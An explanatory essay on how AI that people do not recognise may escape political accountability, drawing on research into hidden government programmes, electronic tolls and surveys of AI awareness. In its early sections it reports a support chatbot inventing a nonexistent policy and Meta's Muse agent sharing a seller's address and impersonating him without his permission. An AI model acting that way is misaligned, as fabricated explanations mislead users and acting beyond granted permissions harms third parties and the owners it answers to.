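# Invisible AI and Democratic Accountability: Does AI That People Do Not Recognise Escape Political Scrutiny?

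## What invisible AI is and why it might matter for democracy

Invisible AI is artificial intelligence that people use or are affected by without recognising it. Whether a system is invisible depends on what people know about it, not on the type of technology, so systems that rank social media posts, write news articles or estimate who will repay a loan can all be invisible. The American political scientist Suzanne Mettler described a similar problem in government. She used the term "submerged state" for benefits that reach citizens through the tax code or private firms, and that draw less public attention than visible programmes because the government's role in them is hard to see. If the same is true of AI, companies and public bodies face less scrutiny when people do not notice that they are using it.

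### Four ways to meet AI without noticing

AI may be involved when a phone's map chooses a route to work, when a support agent with a friendly first name replies to a customer about a software fault, when a local newspaper publishes an article on its website, and when a bank turns down a loan application. A person could encounter all of these in one day and have little reason to suspect AI in any of them.

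The AI in a map app is an embedded feature, meaning that it is part of a product people already know as something else. AI100, a long-running study of AI hosted by Stanford University, noted in 2021 that the public was less aware of the AI in speech-to-text, translation and GPS navigation than of the AI in assistants such as Alexa. The polling company Gallup (2025) still found a gap when it asked Americans about the products they use. Most respondents knew that Siri and Alexa rely on AI, but fewer knew that weather apps, maps and streaming services do, as Jones reported in *Most people don’t know they’re using AI in their everyday apps* (2025). Unlike an assistant, which has a name and a voice, a route on a map looks like ordinary information about the roads.

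An undisclosed chatbot is a program that converses with someone who takes it for a person. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching devices logged them out. Those who asked for help got an email from a support agent called "Sam" that blamed the logouts on a new login policy. Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025) that Sam was a bot and the policy did not exist.

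A stranger case followed in September 2026, within a week of the US release of Muse, an AI agent from Meta that can act on its owner's behalf. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of a man who agreed to buy a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, received an address in Toronto, and went there with his wife and daughter. When he texted that he had arrived, the reply was "yep I'm here!", but nobody came out. He thought throughout that he was writing to the seller, Matt Robb, but Muse had sent the messages and Robb did not know that the buyer existed. Meta says that Muse usually asks for permission, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. In banking, *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report by the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, found chatbots at all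 ten of the country's top commercial banks, and some of the chatbots had human names.

The newspaper article is an example of undisclosed AI-made content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI produced wholly or partly and that carries no notice saying so. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged about 9% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. An outside test found that Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of human-written texts, so such errors can't account for the 9%. The detector can't show how a journalist used AI in an article that mixes human and machine text.

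The bank's letter rests on a score, a number or category that a model assigns to a person and that a lender or official then uses in making a decision. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) points out that algorithms in government mostly inform human decisions and seldom make them alone. This helps to keep the algorithms out of sight, since a letter can carry an official's name without mentioning the score. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, uses a model that combines administrative records into risk scores to help its staff screen child welfare cases.

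### Accountability in three steps

Whether invisible AI matters for democracy depends on what accountability requires. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor might be a minister or an agency, and the forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. In a democracy, this means that citizens learn of a decision, demand reasons for it, and impose consequences, either directly or through institutions that act for them.

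Bovens argued that accountability requires more than transparency, because information can be public without any particular body scrutinising it. The account must also carry the possibility of consequences, although the forum that hears it need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister.

Embedding AI in a product or service makes it harder for people to learn about the decisions behind it. A driver whose map directs her down a residential street doesn't see that a company chose what the software should optimise, so she doesn't know there is a decision she could ask someone to explain. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, makes a related point about cities such as Los Angeles and New York, which use AI to adjust traffic signals. Residents complain once they can see the outcome, but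 designers and officials settled the objectives and trade-offs long before.

The main problem with an undisclosed chatbot is that it can give people false reasons for what happened. Cursor's customers noticed that something was wrong and asked why, but the explanation they got was made up. The keyboard buyer got an apology an hour later, with the excuse that the seller had been "tied up". The wrong person can also be blamed. The buyer had every reason to blame Robb, who says he never gave Muse permission to share his address.

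Undisclosed AI-made content hides an editorial decision from readers, but the larger harm may be to newspapers as a forum, which people rely on to learn what everyone else has decided. Russell and colleagues found made-up claims 8.2 times as often in articles that a detector flagged as AI-generated as in human-written news. They also found flagged opinion pieces in three leading national papers, some under the names of US senators and governors. This second finding is less worrying than it sounds, because politicians have long used speechwriters and a senator who signs an article still has to answer for it.

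When an AI score informs a decision, people can see the decision but cannot demand the reasons for it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk describes the "Catch and Revoke" policy, which the US State Department announced in March 2025. Under it, an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. Within a month and a half, 1,400 visa revocations had been reported. The students received no evidence. The government had announced that it was using AI but did not explain what part the tool had played, so no student could tell whether it had affected their own case. Pamuk concludes that the public could not understand the policy in any detail, let alone question it.

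Bovens's scheme is harder to apply to companies such as Cursor and Meta, because voters do not elect them. Some of Cursor's users cancelled their subscriptions when they found out about Sam, which was a real and quick penalty, but it came from the market. Citizens hold private firms democratically accountable through legislators, regulators and courts, so for three of the woman's four encounters, and for the bank's score, the question is whether citizens press those institutions to act. When a public agency uses the score, the state is the actor and the scheme applies directly.

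### The argument as a chain

The worry about invisible AI can be set out in four links:

1. Recognition: people do not recognise the AI that they use or that affects them.
2. Attribution: so they do not attribute outcomes to it, or to whoever chose to use it.
3. Opinion: so they do not form political views about it, or do not act on the views they have.
4. Pressure: so those who deploy it face less pressure than they would if it were visible.

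An expert essay in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The voices of the voiceless will continue to be underrepresented* comes close to this idea. Its author expects much of the change AI brings to be invisible, and says the consequences depend on whether the public becomes aware of AI's role in daily life.

Each link can fail on its own, and later sections test them in turn. On attribution, for example, a claimant who is refused benefits can correctly blame the benefits office, appeal, and write to her representative without ever hearing that a model scored her claim. But she probably doesn't know that the model may have misjudged many people in the same way, so she treats a systematic fault as her own bad luck.

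Recognising AI in everyday products may not make people more critical of it. They may form their views from the news, films or fear for their jobs, whether or not they know that the map on their phone uses AI. Or they may think better of AI when they find out that the map uses it. The government gets less credit as well as less scrutiny for the hidden benefits Mettler describes, and a firm whose useful AI goes unnoticed may also be missing out on goodwill.

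Political pressure does not always need widespread public awareness. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and its maker does not disclose how it works. Investigative journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants went on to do and reported a bias against Black defendants, which the company disputes. Their investigation did not depend on any defendant noticing anything. Public awareness can also fail to create pressure, because people can hold strong views about AI and still vote on other issues.

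The last link also depends on how the pressure that deployers face now compares with the pressure they would face if the same AI were visible. Nobody can observe this comparison directly, so the evidence has to come from experiments and from parallels such as Mettler's.

One objection to invisible AI holds even if it has no effect on how people vote. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people need to be able to recognise and anticipate how they are governed if they are to accept that rule as rightful. On this view, a hidden score in a benefits office is wrong in itself. The argument applies much less to a streaming service.

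### Recognition, awareness and concealment

The chain depends on recognition, which means knowing that a particular product, message or decision involves AI. General awareness means having heard of AI. Knowing that AI does a certain kind of job falls between the two and is easy to mistake for recognition. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a UK survey, found that 93% of people had heard of driverless cars but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Even people in the 18% who claim benefits can't tell from that knowledge alone whether a model scored their own claim.

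Failing to recognise AI also differs from having it concealed from you, because often nobody is hiding it. An essay published by the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development (CIRSD) in the early days of ChatGPT already used the term "Invisible AI" and treated invisibility as success, expressing the hope that the technology would settle into "a sublime indifference". Concealment requires someone to withhold the fact, and intent is hard to establish from outside. Giving a support bot a human name looks like concealment, but it could be mere thoughtlessness. In the Marketplace case, the seller himself did not know AI was involved. Russell and colleagues explicitly draw no conclusions about the intent of any journalist or newspaper.

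Secrecy about how a system works is another separate issue. A defendant who knows that COMPAS has scored him is not dealing with invisible AI, even if he can find out little about the score. These differences matter for remedies. A law that requires companies to disclose their chatbots can address concealment, but it may do little about AI that companies advertise openly and customers still don't notice.

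Many US adults are concerned about AI but seem not to recognise it in products they use. In Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026*, 96% of US adults said they knew at least a little about AI, and by June 2026 the Pew Research Center found 52% more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. When Gallup asked in late 2024, only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, although 99% had used at least one of six common products that contain AI.

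People may deny using AI partly because of what they take the word to mean. When Gottfried and colleagues asked adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, so a person who says she doesn't use AI may not be counting her weather app. That would make the Gallup gap less alarming as a measure of ignorance. It would not help the woman with the bank letter, because people who worry mainly about chatbots can overlook the score in her file.

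## How hidden government programmes escape political attention

In 2008 interviewers asked a national sample of Americans whether they had ever used a government social programme, and only 43% said they had. When the interviewers then named 21 federal programmes, about 95% of those who had said no turned out to have used at least one. Mettler and Koch (2012), in *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program*, argue that many of these people had received help through the submerged state. For example, homeowners who pay less tax because they have a mortgage receive a subsidy without an official handing it to them.

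The comparison between such benefits and invisible AI draws on research into policy feedback, the effect of existing policies on what citizens think and do politically. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes two ways this happens. Policies give people resources and incentives, as when a state pension provides an income and a reason to vote for whoever protects it. Policies also give voters information about what the government does, whom it helps and whether their representatives are looking after them, and this information depends on what voters can see.

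### Visibility and traceability

Pierson took two conditions that must hold before ordinary voters respond to a policy from *The Logic of Congressional Action*, a 1990 book by the political scientist Douglas Arnold. The first is visibility, which means that voters experience an outcome noticeable enough to make them ask about its cause. The second is traceability, which means that they can link that outcome to something the government did. Traceability also requires a link to a decision-maker, because voters need someone to reward or punish.

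The connection between a policy's effects and political blame can break at several points. People who live near a toxic dump can talk to their neighbours and discover that they share a problem, but people whose disability payments shrink rarely know anyone else in the same position. Consumers notice high prices but seldom blame trade policy, because tariffs affect prices only through several steps. Producers, who see the effect of tariffs in their profits, are much quicker to act. When failures in the US savings and loan industry cost the Treasury a huge amount, the cost was obvious, but the legislative history was so tangled that even angry taxpayers could not tell which politicians were responsible.

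None of this depends on how much a policy helps or hurts anyone, so politicians can choose designs that deliver benefits early and visibly and delay the costs until few people connect them with the original decision. They can also make changes automatic, for example by tying a benefit to inflation, so that no one appears to have decided anything. Tax expenditures, which are subsidies given through lower taxes, attract little attention because legislatures do not scrutinise them every year as they do ordinary spending. Pierson thought it was probably no accident that the benefits of tax expenditures go disproportionately to small groups of wealthy people.

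Soss and Schram (2006), in *A Public Transformed*, studied the American welfare reforms of the 1990s using a framework that pairs visibility with proximity. Visibility is how much a policy matters to the general public, which is closer to issue salience than to Arnold's noticeable outcome. Proximity is how far a policy is a tangible presence in people's own lives. Soss and Schram expect the strongest feedback from policies that are both visible and proximate, and very little from policies that are neither. The hidden welfare state of tax breaks falls in between, since millions of people claim the breaks on their own tax forms and hardly think about them. Everyday AI also falls in between. A route on a phone is as proximate as a policy could be, but almost nobody has a political opinion about it. Mettler and Koch asked whether proximity is enough to influence people when visibility is low.

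### What people say about benefits they have used

The survey, the Social and Governmental Issues and Participation Study, had a random national sample of 1,000 people, plus an extra 200 aged 18 to 34 and another 200 from households with incomes below $35,000. Interviewers asked the general question at the start, before mentioning any particular programme. If a respondent later hesitated over one of the 21 programmes, the interviewer described it. Only 4% of the sample had used none of the programmes, and the average person had used between four and five.

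Mettler and Koch divided the programmes into submerged ones and direct ones, which government delivers mostly by itself. They then looked at how many users of each programme had said at the start that they had never used any government social programme.

| Programme | How the benefit reaches people | Users who said they had never used a government social programme |
|---|---|---|
| Education savings accounts | Tax code | 64% |
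| Employer health insurance | Tax exemption, through the employer | 64% |
| Home mortgage interest deduction | Tax code | 60% |
| Student loans | Subsidised lending | 53% |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | Tax code | 47% |
| Social Security pensions | Payments from government | 44% |
| Medicare (health insurance, mainly for older people) | Government, sometimes through a private insurer | 40% |
| Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) | Government | 28% |
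| Food stamps | Government, for use in ordinary shops | 25% |

Among people who had claimed the mortgage deduction, 60% said that the government had never helped them, compared with 57% of the whole sample, which suggests that claiming it did not make them more aware of the government's role. The figure is much lower for programmes such as food stamps and Medicaid. Mettler and Koch think this is because people notice the government more when they have to deal with it repeatedly to get and keep a benefit, and less when eligibility is automatic or when a college or an insurer stands in between.

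Income could explain the same pattern, since richer people claim more tax breaks and may also be readier to deny that they have had help. Mettler and Koch tried to address this in two stages. They first used sex, race, ethnicity, age, education and income to predict how many direct and how many submerged programmes each person had used. They then tested whether the predicted numbers were associated with answering yes to the general question, controlling for every first-stage variable except income. This method assumes that income affects the answer only through the programmes a person uses. People with higher predicted use of direct programmes were more likely to answer yes, and people with higher predicted use of submerged programmes were less likely to do so.

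These two results amount to the same finding. With the other characteristics held constant, the predicted number of programmes varies only with income, so both models relate the answer to income, on different scales. The published tables support this, since the two models fit the data equally well to two decimal places and have identical coefficients for ideology, party, political knowledge and opinion of welfare. The results would look the same if richer people simply disliked being associated with social programmes. Mettler and Koch have a partial reply, which is that income did not predict the answer in a single-stage model, or when they used disability or unemployment instead of income to predict the number of programmes.

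The Earned Income Tax Credit and food stamps both go to people on low incomes, yet 47% of those who had claimed the credit denied using a government social programme, against 25% of those who had used food stamps. Among recipients of Pell Grants, which go to poorer students through their colleges, the figure was 43%. Differences in income alone would not explain these gaps.

What people know and believe also affects their answers. Mettler and Koch asked four factual questions about American politics, such as who decides whether a law is constitutional. Among people alike in other respects, the predicted probability of acknowledging a social programme was about 0.30 for those who got one question right and above 0.50 for those who got all four. It was 0.31 for extreme conservatives and 0.54 for extreme liberals. Party made no significant difference once the model included ideology.

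The gap between conservatives and liberals suggests another explanation for the survey's results. People may know that the government has helped them but reject the phrase "government social program", which many Americans associate with welfare and undeserving recipients. To test this, Mettler and Koch used each person's opinion of welfare as a stand-in for the stigma. People with a very unfavourable opinion had a 0.35 probability of saying yes, against 0.48 for those with a very favourable one, so stigma seems to matter. But the association between programme type and people's answers remained when they added this measure and the others to the model. They also checked whether people disown benefits that they regard as earned, as in the notorious demand that government keep its hands off Medicare. Medicare users were more likely than similar people to say yes.

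This doesn't rule out the rival reading. Opinion of welfare is a rough measure of how a phrase sounds to people, the analysis rests on a single question, and Mettler and Koch suggest experiments with other wordings. A quarter of food stamp users said no, and it is hard to believe that all of them had failed to notice the government's role. The total of 57% therefore mixes people who did not see that role with people who would not admit it, and the differences between programmes are better evidence of visibility than the total. Gallup's figures on AI use have the same weakness, because they depend on what people count as AI.

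People who acknowledged using a social programme differed only modestly in their opinions from those who did not. They were more likely to support government health insurance and to oppose privatising Social Security. When Mettler and Koch controlled for ideology and party, the link with health insurance became much weaker, and a link with support for guaranteed coverage, even if it meant higher taxes, was no longer statistically significant. The link with opposition to privatising Social Security held. These are correlations, and people who approve of government may simply be more willing to admit using its programmes.

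### What happens when people learn about a hidden programme

Mettler and Matt Guardino tested this in an experiment, also in 2008. They asked 526 adults for their views on three tax breaks, gave them some information, and asked again. One group read a two-sentence description of what each tax break was for and how it worked. In this group, average support on a scale from 0 to 4 rose by 0.26 points for the mortgage deduction and by 0.24 for a tax credit for retirement savings.

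Another group read the same description and also learned how the money was distributed, for example that most of the benefit of the mortgage deduction in 2005 went to households making $100,000 or more. This time support fell by 0.72 points for the mortgage deduction and 0.48 for the retirement credit. Opposition to the mortgage deduction rose from 7% to 58% among low-income people, while the views of high-income people barely changed. Support for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which mainly helps poorer workers, rose in both groups.

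If AI works the same way, a driver who learns only that her map app uses AI is unlikely to turn against it. She would need to know something more specific, such as whose streets now carry the extra traffic.

*Do Means of Program Delivery and Distributional Consequences Affect Policy Support* (Ashok and Huber, 2019) raises several objections to this experiment. No group answered the questions twice without receiving information in between, so some of the change could come from being asked again. Much of the change also seemed to come from people who had first said "don't know". And the information about who gained both told people the facts and prompted them to judge the policy by its fairness. The first objection is the easiest to answer, because people told how the benefits were distributed were afterwards 1.25 points less favourable to the mortgage deduction than people given only the description,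 and both groups had answered twice.

In their own experiment, Ashok and Huber gave everyone information about distribution but varied how it was framed. Some respondents read that the mortgage deduction was worth about twice as many dollars to households earning $75,000 to $200,000 as to those earning less. Others read that, as a share of income, it was worth about twice as much to the lower earners. Both statements are true. The first group understood that the policy favoured the wealthy and thought it increased inequality more, but both groups supported it equally. For unemployment insurance, the framing changed support by only 0.12 points on a five-point scale.

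The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Ashok and Huber compared two informed groups, so we can learn little from their experiment about what happens when an uninformed person becomes informed. Their contrast between income groups was also milder than the other experiment's. But they show that people can know a popular policy is unfair and still support it.

They also found that many people prefer indirect help when told how it will be delivered. About 3,300 respondents judged two imaginary programmes, one for feeding newborns and their mothers and one for job training. Some read that the money would arrive on a debit card or in a bank account, and others that it would arrive as a tax credit of the same value. Support for the tax credit was higher by 0.125 points for nutrition, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and by 0.136 points for training. So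 politicians who put benefits into the tax code may be giving voters what they want rather than trying to hide anything.

But respondents' reasons weaken this defence. They thought that the tax credit would cost the government less and, for job training, that it would add less to their own taxes. A $7,000 credit costs the Treasury the same as a $7,000 deposit, apart from differences in administration and in how many people claim. If the preference comes partly from a mistake about cost, people like indirect spending partly because its cost is hard to see, which is close to what Mettler claims.

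### Tolls that drivers stop noticing

Tax breaks hide a benefit. The best study of hidden costs is *E-ZTax* (2009), by the economist Amy Finkelstein. It explains that American toll roads, bridges and tunnels began in the late 1980s to let drivers pay with an electronic device instead of cash at the booth.

Drivers who paid tolls electronically often did not know how much they paid. Finkelstein surveyed 214 people who had driven on the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show. When she asked what toll they had paid, 62% of electronic payers said they didn't know and guessed only when pressed, compared with 2% of cash payers. Among electronic payers, 85% got the amount wrong, against 31% of cash payers. A separate survey of regular commuters into New York found a similar gap. The electronic payers tended to guess too high, so they did not think the road was cheaper than it was.

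Finkelstein then collected toll histories, covering 50 years on average, for 123 roads, bridges and tunnels, 87 of which had adopted electronic collection by 2005. Because they adopted it in different years, she could compare toll changes at each one with changes elsewhere at the same time. After adoption, tolls rose about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than they otherwise would have, compared with an average yearly rise of 2%. She estimates that after about 14 years, when about 60% of tolls were paid electronically, tolls were 20 to 40% higher than they would have been with cash alone.

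She also found that, under cash collection, toll increases were about 75% smaller in state election years, presumably because the officials who set tolls, or the politicians who appointed them, feared annoying voters. This difference shrank under electronic collection. The effect is clearest in years when only the legislature was up for election, with little sign of it in years with a race for governor.

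Toll authorities chose when to adopt the technology, so an authority that planned to raise tolls anyway might have adopted it for that reason. But Finkelstein found no unusual movement in tolls, traffic or revenue in the five years before adoption, and accounting for construction projects did not change the results. Cheaper toll collection can't explain the rise either, since an authority with lower running costs needs less money from drivers. None of these alternatives would explain why elections came to matter less in setting tolls. The toll study is therefore stronger causal evidence than anything in the survey of social programmes.

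Some of the rise in tolls probably has little to do with voters, though. Drivers who paid electronically also cut back less when tolls went up, so an authority that only wanted revenue would have had a reason to charge more. Finkelstein also observed what officials did but did not measure what voters thought. Her results fit the idea that hidden costs meet less resistance, but she infers that resistance from how toll increases were timed around elections.

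### When visibility does not lead to politics

Government help is more visible to some groups than to others. In Mettler and Koch's data, African Americans had used on average 0.8 more direct programmes than other people with similar incomes, ages and education, and Hispanic respondents had used 0.4 fewer submerged ones. However, the people who denied using social programmes did not differ significantly from everyone else by race or ethnicity, so these differences in exposure did not produce a simple gap in recognition.

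Visibility can also be a disadvantage. The most visible programmes often require claimants to prove repeatedly that they qualify. In a review of the research, the political scientist Andrea Campbell notes that policy feedback can discourage participation as well as encourage it, and can lead people to believe that they count for little as citizens. A benefit claimant who knows that a computer is scoring her may reach the same conclusion and avoid politics altogether.

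Many highly visible policies also change public opinion much less than their supporters expect. Few subjects in American politics drew more attention in the 1990s than welfare reform, but Soss and Schram found that the reform did little to make the public more willing to help the poor, although it did make welfare less prominent as an issue. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance, was at least as prominent. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* tracked public attitudes to the law and people's experience of its benefits from 2010 to 2014. It concluded that the law's effects on opinion depended on how its design interacted with political conditions and people's existing motivations. Visibility looks more like a precondition for feedback than a cause of it, and making AI visible would not by itself create a political response.

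### How far the comparison with AI holds

The lesson from government programmes that applies best to AI is that people can miss the part someone else's decision played in their circumstances. Mettler and Koch suggest that people who don't see the government's role may credit their own efforts, or the market, for what they have. A borrower who doesn't know that a model scored her is likely to make the same kind of mistake and blame a refusal on her own finances.

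Organised interests also have an advantage when AI is hidden. In Pierson's account, producers know what a tariff is worth to them, while consumers don't know that it raises the price they pay. Similarly, a company that sells scoring software knows what a new rule on credit scores would cost it and can pay someone to follow the legislation, but borrowers who don't know about the score can't tell that the rule concerns them. The company would have this advantage even if borrowers had far more to gain in total than it had to lose.

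Other parts of the comparison fail because submerged policies hide benefits, whereas invisible AI can also hide harms. People have no particular reason to ask about a benefit they haven't noticed, but they often want to know why they have lost something. A refused loan meets Arnold's first condition, a visible outcome, but lacks traceability. Some harms meet neither condition, as when an algorithm never shows a worker a job advertisement and the worker doesn't know they missed it.

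The political effects also differ, because a government loses credit for hidden benefits while a company or agency avoids blame for hidden harms. Electronic tolls are a closer parallel to hidden harms than the mortgage deduction is, because a toll is a cost. The toll study also has the best causal evidence.

But unlike a bank, a toll authority answers to elected politicians. Policy feedback is a theory about what voters do when they learn something about their government. With private AI, a political response has to go through regulators and legislators, and this extra step makes it less likely. Angry customers may also leave, as some of Cursor's did. AI in a benefits office is much closer to the cases that Mettler and Finkelstein studied.

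Submerged policies are also easier for experts to find than invisible AI. Anyone can count social tax expenditures in the federal budget documents. Mettler and Koch found 81 in 1981 and 151 in 2010, when they cost more than $1 trillion a year. Economists and journalists can see these programmes even when the people who benefit from them do not. Outsiders have a much harder time counting the uses of AI inside private companies, so in this respect invisible AI may be better hidden than anything in the submerged state.

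### A wrongly refused loan

Some arithmetic helps to show where the political response gets lost. Suppose that a bank's model wrongly refuses 10,000 creditworthy people. For one of them to complain about the model, she has to notice that the refusal was a mistake, attribute it to the model, and then take the trouble to complain to a regulator or a politician. The probability that all three happen is the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

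P(complains about the model) = P(notices) × P(attributes, if she notices) × P(complains, if she notices and attributes)

The probabilities in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10,000 applicants. Half of them notice the mistake, one in ten of those attributes it to a model, and one in five of those complains. That produces 100 complaints about the model (10,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2). If the refusal letter mentioned the model, and this raised attribution to six in ten while the other two rates stayed the same, there would be 600 complaints (10,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2).

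The other people who noticed the mistake may complain too. In the first case, 4,500 applicants know that the bank got it wrong but don't know that a model was involved. If one in five of them complains, the regulator receives 900 more letters, each about one person's treatment by one bank. In the second case, there are 2,000 such applicants and 400 such letters. Both cases produce 1,000 complaints in total. On these assumptions, invisibility doesn't reduce the number of complaints, but it changes what they are about. A bank can settle 900 separate complaints and leave the model running, unless somebody at the regulator reads the letters together and sees the pattern.

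The result depends heavily on how many applicants notice the mistake, because naming the model helps only where people already suspect that something has gone wrong. If most applicants assume that a bank must know what it is doing, perhaps only one in ten notices. A letter that names the model then produces 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 120 complaints, hardly more than the 100 that the bank would have received from more suspicious customers if it had said nothing.

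The averages also hide who complains. In Mettler and Koch's survey, people who knew more about politics were more likely to recognise the government's help, and there is little reason to think AI would be different. The 100 people who trace their refusal to the model and write to a regulator will probably be better informed than the other 9,900, so a regulator who relies on their letters will learn least about the applicants least able to protect themselves.

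## How often people recognise the AI they meet

In a Gallup survey, 36% of US adults said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, although 99% had used at least one of six kinds of such product. The survey had much the same design as Mettler and Koch's. It asked 3,975 adults the general question and, separately, which of the six kinds of product they had used. Gallup ran it between 26 November and 4 December 2024 with Telescope, a non-profit that works on the effects of new technology. Some press reports reversed the 36% figure. Tech Brew (2025), for example, wrote that 64% of people reported using such products.

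The margin of error is at most 2.6 points, so chance can't explain the gap. It is less clear what the two figures measure.

Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) lists the six products as navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media. ChatGPT was not on the list, so someone who had used it that week could truthfully say they had used AI without knowing that their weather app uses AI too. The 36% may therefore overstate how many people recognised AI in the listed products.

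The 99% figure depends on which products Gallup chose. When Gallup asked about a different six in 2017, the total was 85%. Navigation apps alone accounted for 84%, so the other five, including streaming, ride-sharing and smart thermostats, added only one point. The 2024 list included weather apps, shopping sites and social media, and few American adults go a week without using any of those. The 99% therefore reflects little more than the fact that nearly everyone uses a phone or a computer.

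### What people count as AI

There may be no clear line between AI and other software, which complicates the comment by Gallup researcher Ellyn Maese to Axios that people are confused about "what is just a computer program versus what is truly AI". The survey defined AI as computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. That could include a pocket calculator, since arithmetic once required a clerk. A map app can find the shortest route with a method that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in the 1950s, then use machine learning to predict the traffic. A software engineer who knows this might reasonably say that her map app is not AI, and Gallup would count her as unaware that she uses AI.

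This problem arises much less with government programmes. The law settles whether the government pays for a student loan, even if people dislike the phrase "government social program", but nothing comparable settles whether a weather app is AI.

Accountability depends less on the label "AI" than on what people know about the system. Someone who complains about "the algorithm" and knows that a company tuned it to keep her scrolling knows enough to ask the company why, even if she tells Gallup that she never uses AI. People can also know that a product is advertised as AI and have no idea that anyone chose what it should do.

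Chatbots were by far the most common answer when Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind. Robots and science fiction followed with 8%, images and videos with 7%, and virtual assistants and social media with 2% each. No published category covers maps, weather, streaming, loans or benefits, although 16% of the answers fell under "other". The answers suggest what people have in mind when an interviewer asks how often they use AI, although people who think first of ChatGPT may also know that Netflix uses AI to recommend films.

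The same survey asked people how often they think they interact with AI. While 36% said several times a day or more, 34% said less often than several times a week. Many of that 34% are probably wrong if maps and social feeds count as AI, but most may be right if only chatbots count, because about half of adults never use one.

In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 79% of AI experts thought that people in the US interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of the public said that they did. Experts probably define AI more broadly than the public does, which would explain some of the gap.

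Search summaries avoid much of the argument over definitions, since anyone would count them as AI and Google labels its own "AI Overview". When Gottfried and colleagues asked people whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results, 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% were not sure. Some who said no may have read them without noticing, which a survey can't detect by asking them. Fewer people were unsure when the question explained what the AI does. Pew told people with a thermostat at home that some models learn heating patterns by themselves, and only 4% then said they were unsure whether theirs used AI.

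### Knowing about AI when someone asks

In December 2022, Pew tested people's knowledge more directly, with a quiz. It gave 11,004 US adults six multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers and a "not sure" option. On customer service, the wrong answers included a page of frequently asked questions and an online feedback survey, as Pew Research Center's *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life* shows. The results appear in Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*:

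| Use of AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68% |
| Customer service chatbots | 65% |
| Product recommendations based on past purchases | 64% |
| Security cameras that recognise faces | 62% |
| Personalised music playlists | 57% |
| Email services that sort out spam | 51% |

On average, people got 3.7 out of six right, and 30% got all six. These scores somewhat overstate what people know, because people can guess. If everyone who didn't know the answer had picked one of the four answers at random, a score of 51% on spam would mean that only about 35% knew it (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.51). The "not sure" option must have reduced guessing, so the real figure probably lies between 35% and 51%.

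Even with that correction, the quiz gives a more favourable picture than Gallup's 36%. The two surveys were two years apart and asked about different things, but their results fit together fairly well. Pew asked people to pick out the AI from a short list, whereas Gallup left them to recall it from their own week. Many people apparently know that AI recommends songs but don't think of it while listening to one. A reminder could help these people because they already know this.

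People seem to know much less about AI that helps to make decisions about them. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports the same UK survey from late 2024 as the Ada Lovelace Institute did. Interviewers described each use of AI and asked people whether they had heard of it. While 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing, only 24% had heard of AI that assesses loan eligibility, and 18% had heard of its use in welfare assessments. Some people may not have heard of these uses because they had never applied for a loan or a benefit. But most applicants scored by a model would lack the general knowledge that might lead them to suspect it.

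### Suspecting AI without being able to point to it

More recent UK surveys show that people expect to meet AI everywhere but have trouble saying where. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 70% of the 2,055 UK adults Deltapoll surveyed in June 2026 thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. People can believe this without recognising AI in any particular product. The survey also found that 42% deliberately limit their AI use, largely because of worries about privacy and security, but they can only limit the AI they notice. Someone who avoids ChatGPT to protect his privacy may still let a map app record everywhere he goes.

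Official statistics also concentrate on AI that people use knowingly. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97% were aware of AI. In the previous three months, 56% had used AI that produces human-like text or speech, 54% had used a digital assistant and 14% had used robotic technology such as a self-driving vacuum cleaner. These are all tools that people operate themselves. A borrower whom a model has scored doesn't count as an AI user on that basis, so the figures can leave out people with good reason to question how AI is used.

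The public appears even less aware of AI in government in a 2026 survey of 1,000 UK adults, 75% of whom could not name one way the government uses it (Government Transformation, *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds*). Appian, which commissioned the survey, has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells process automation and used the results to argue that government should build AI into its core processes.

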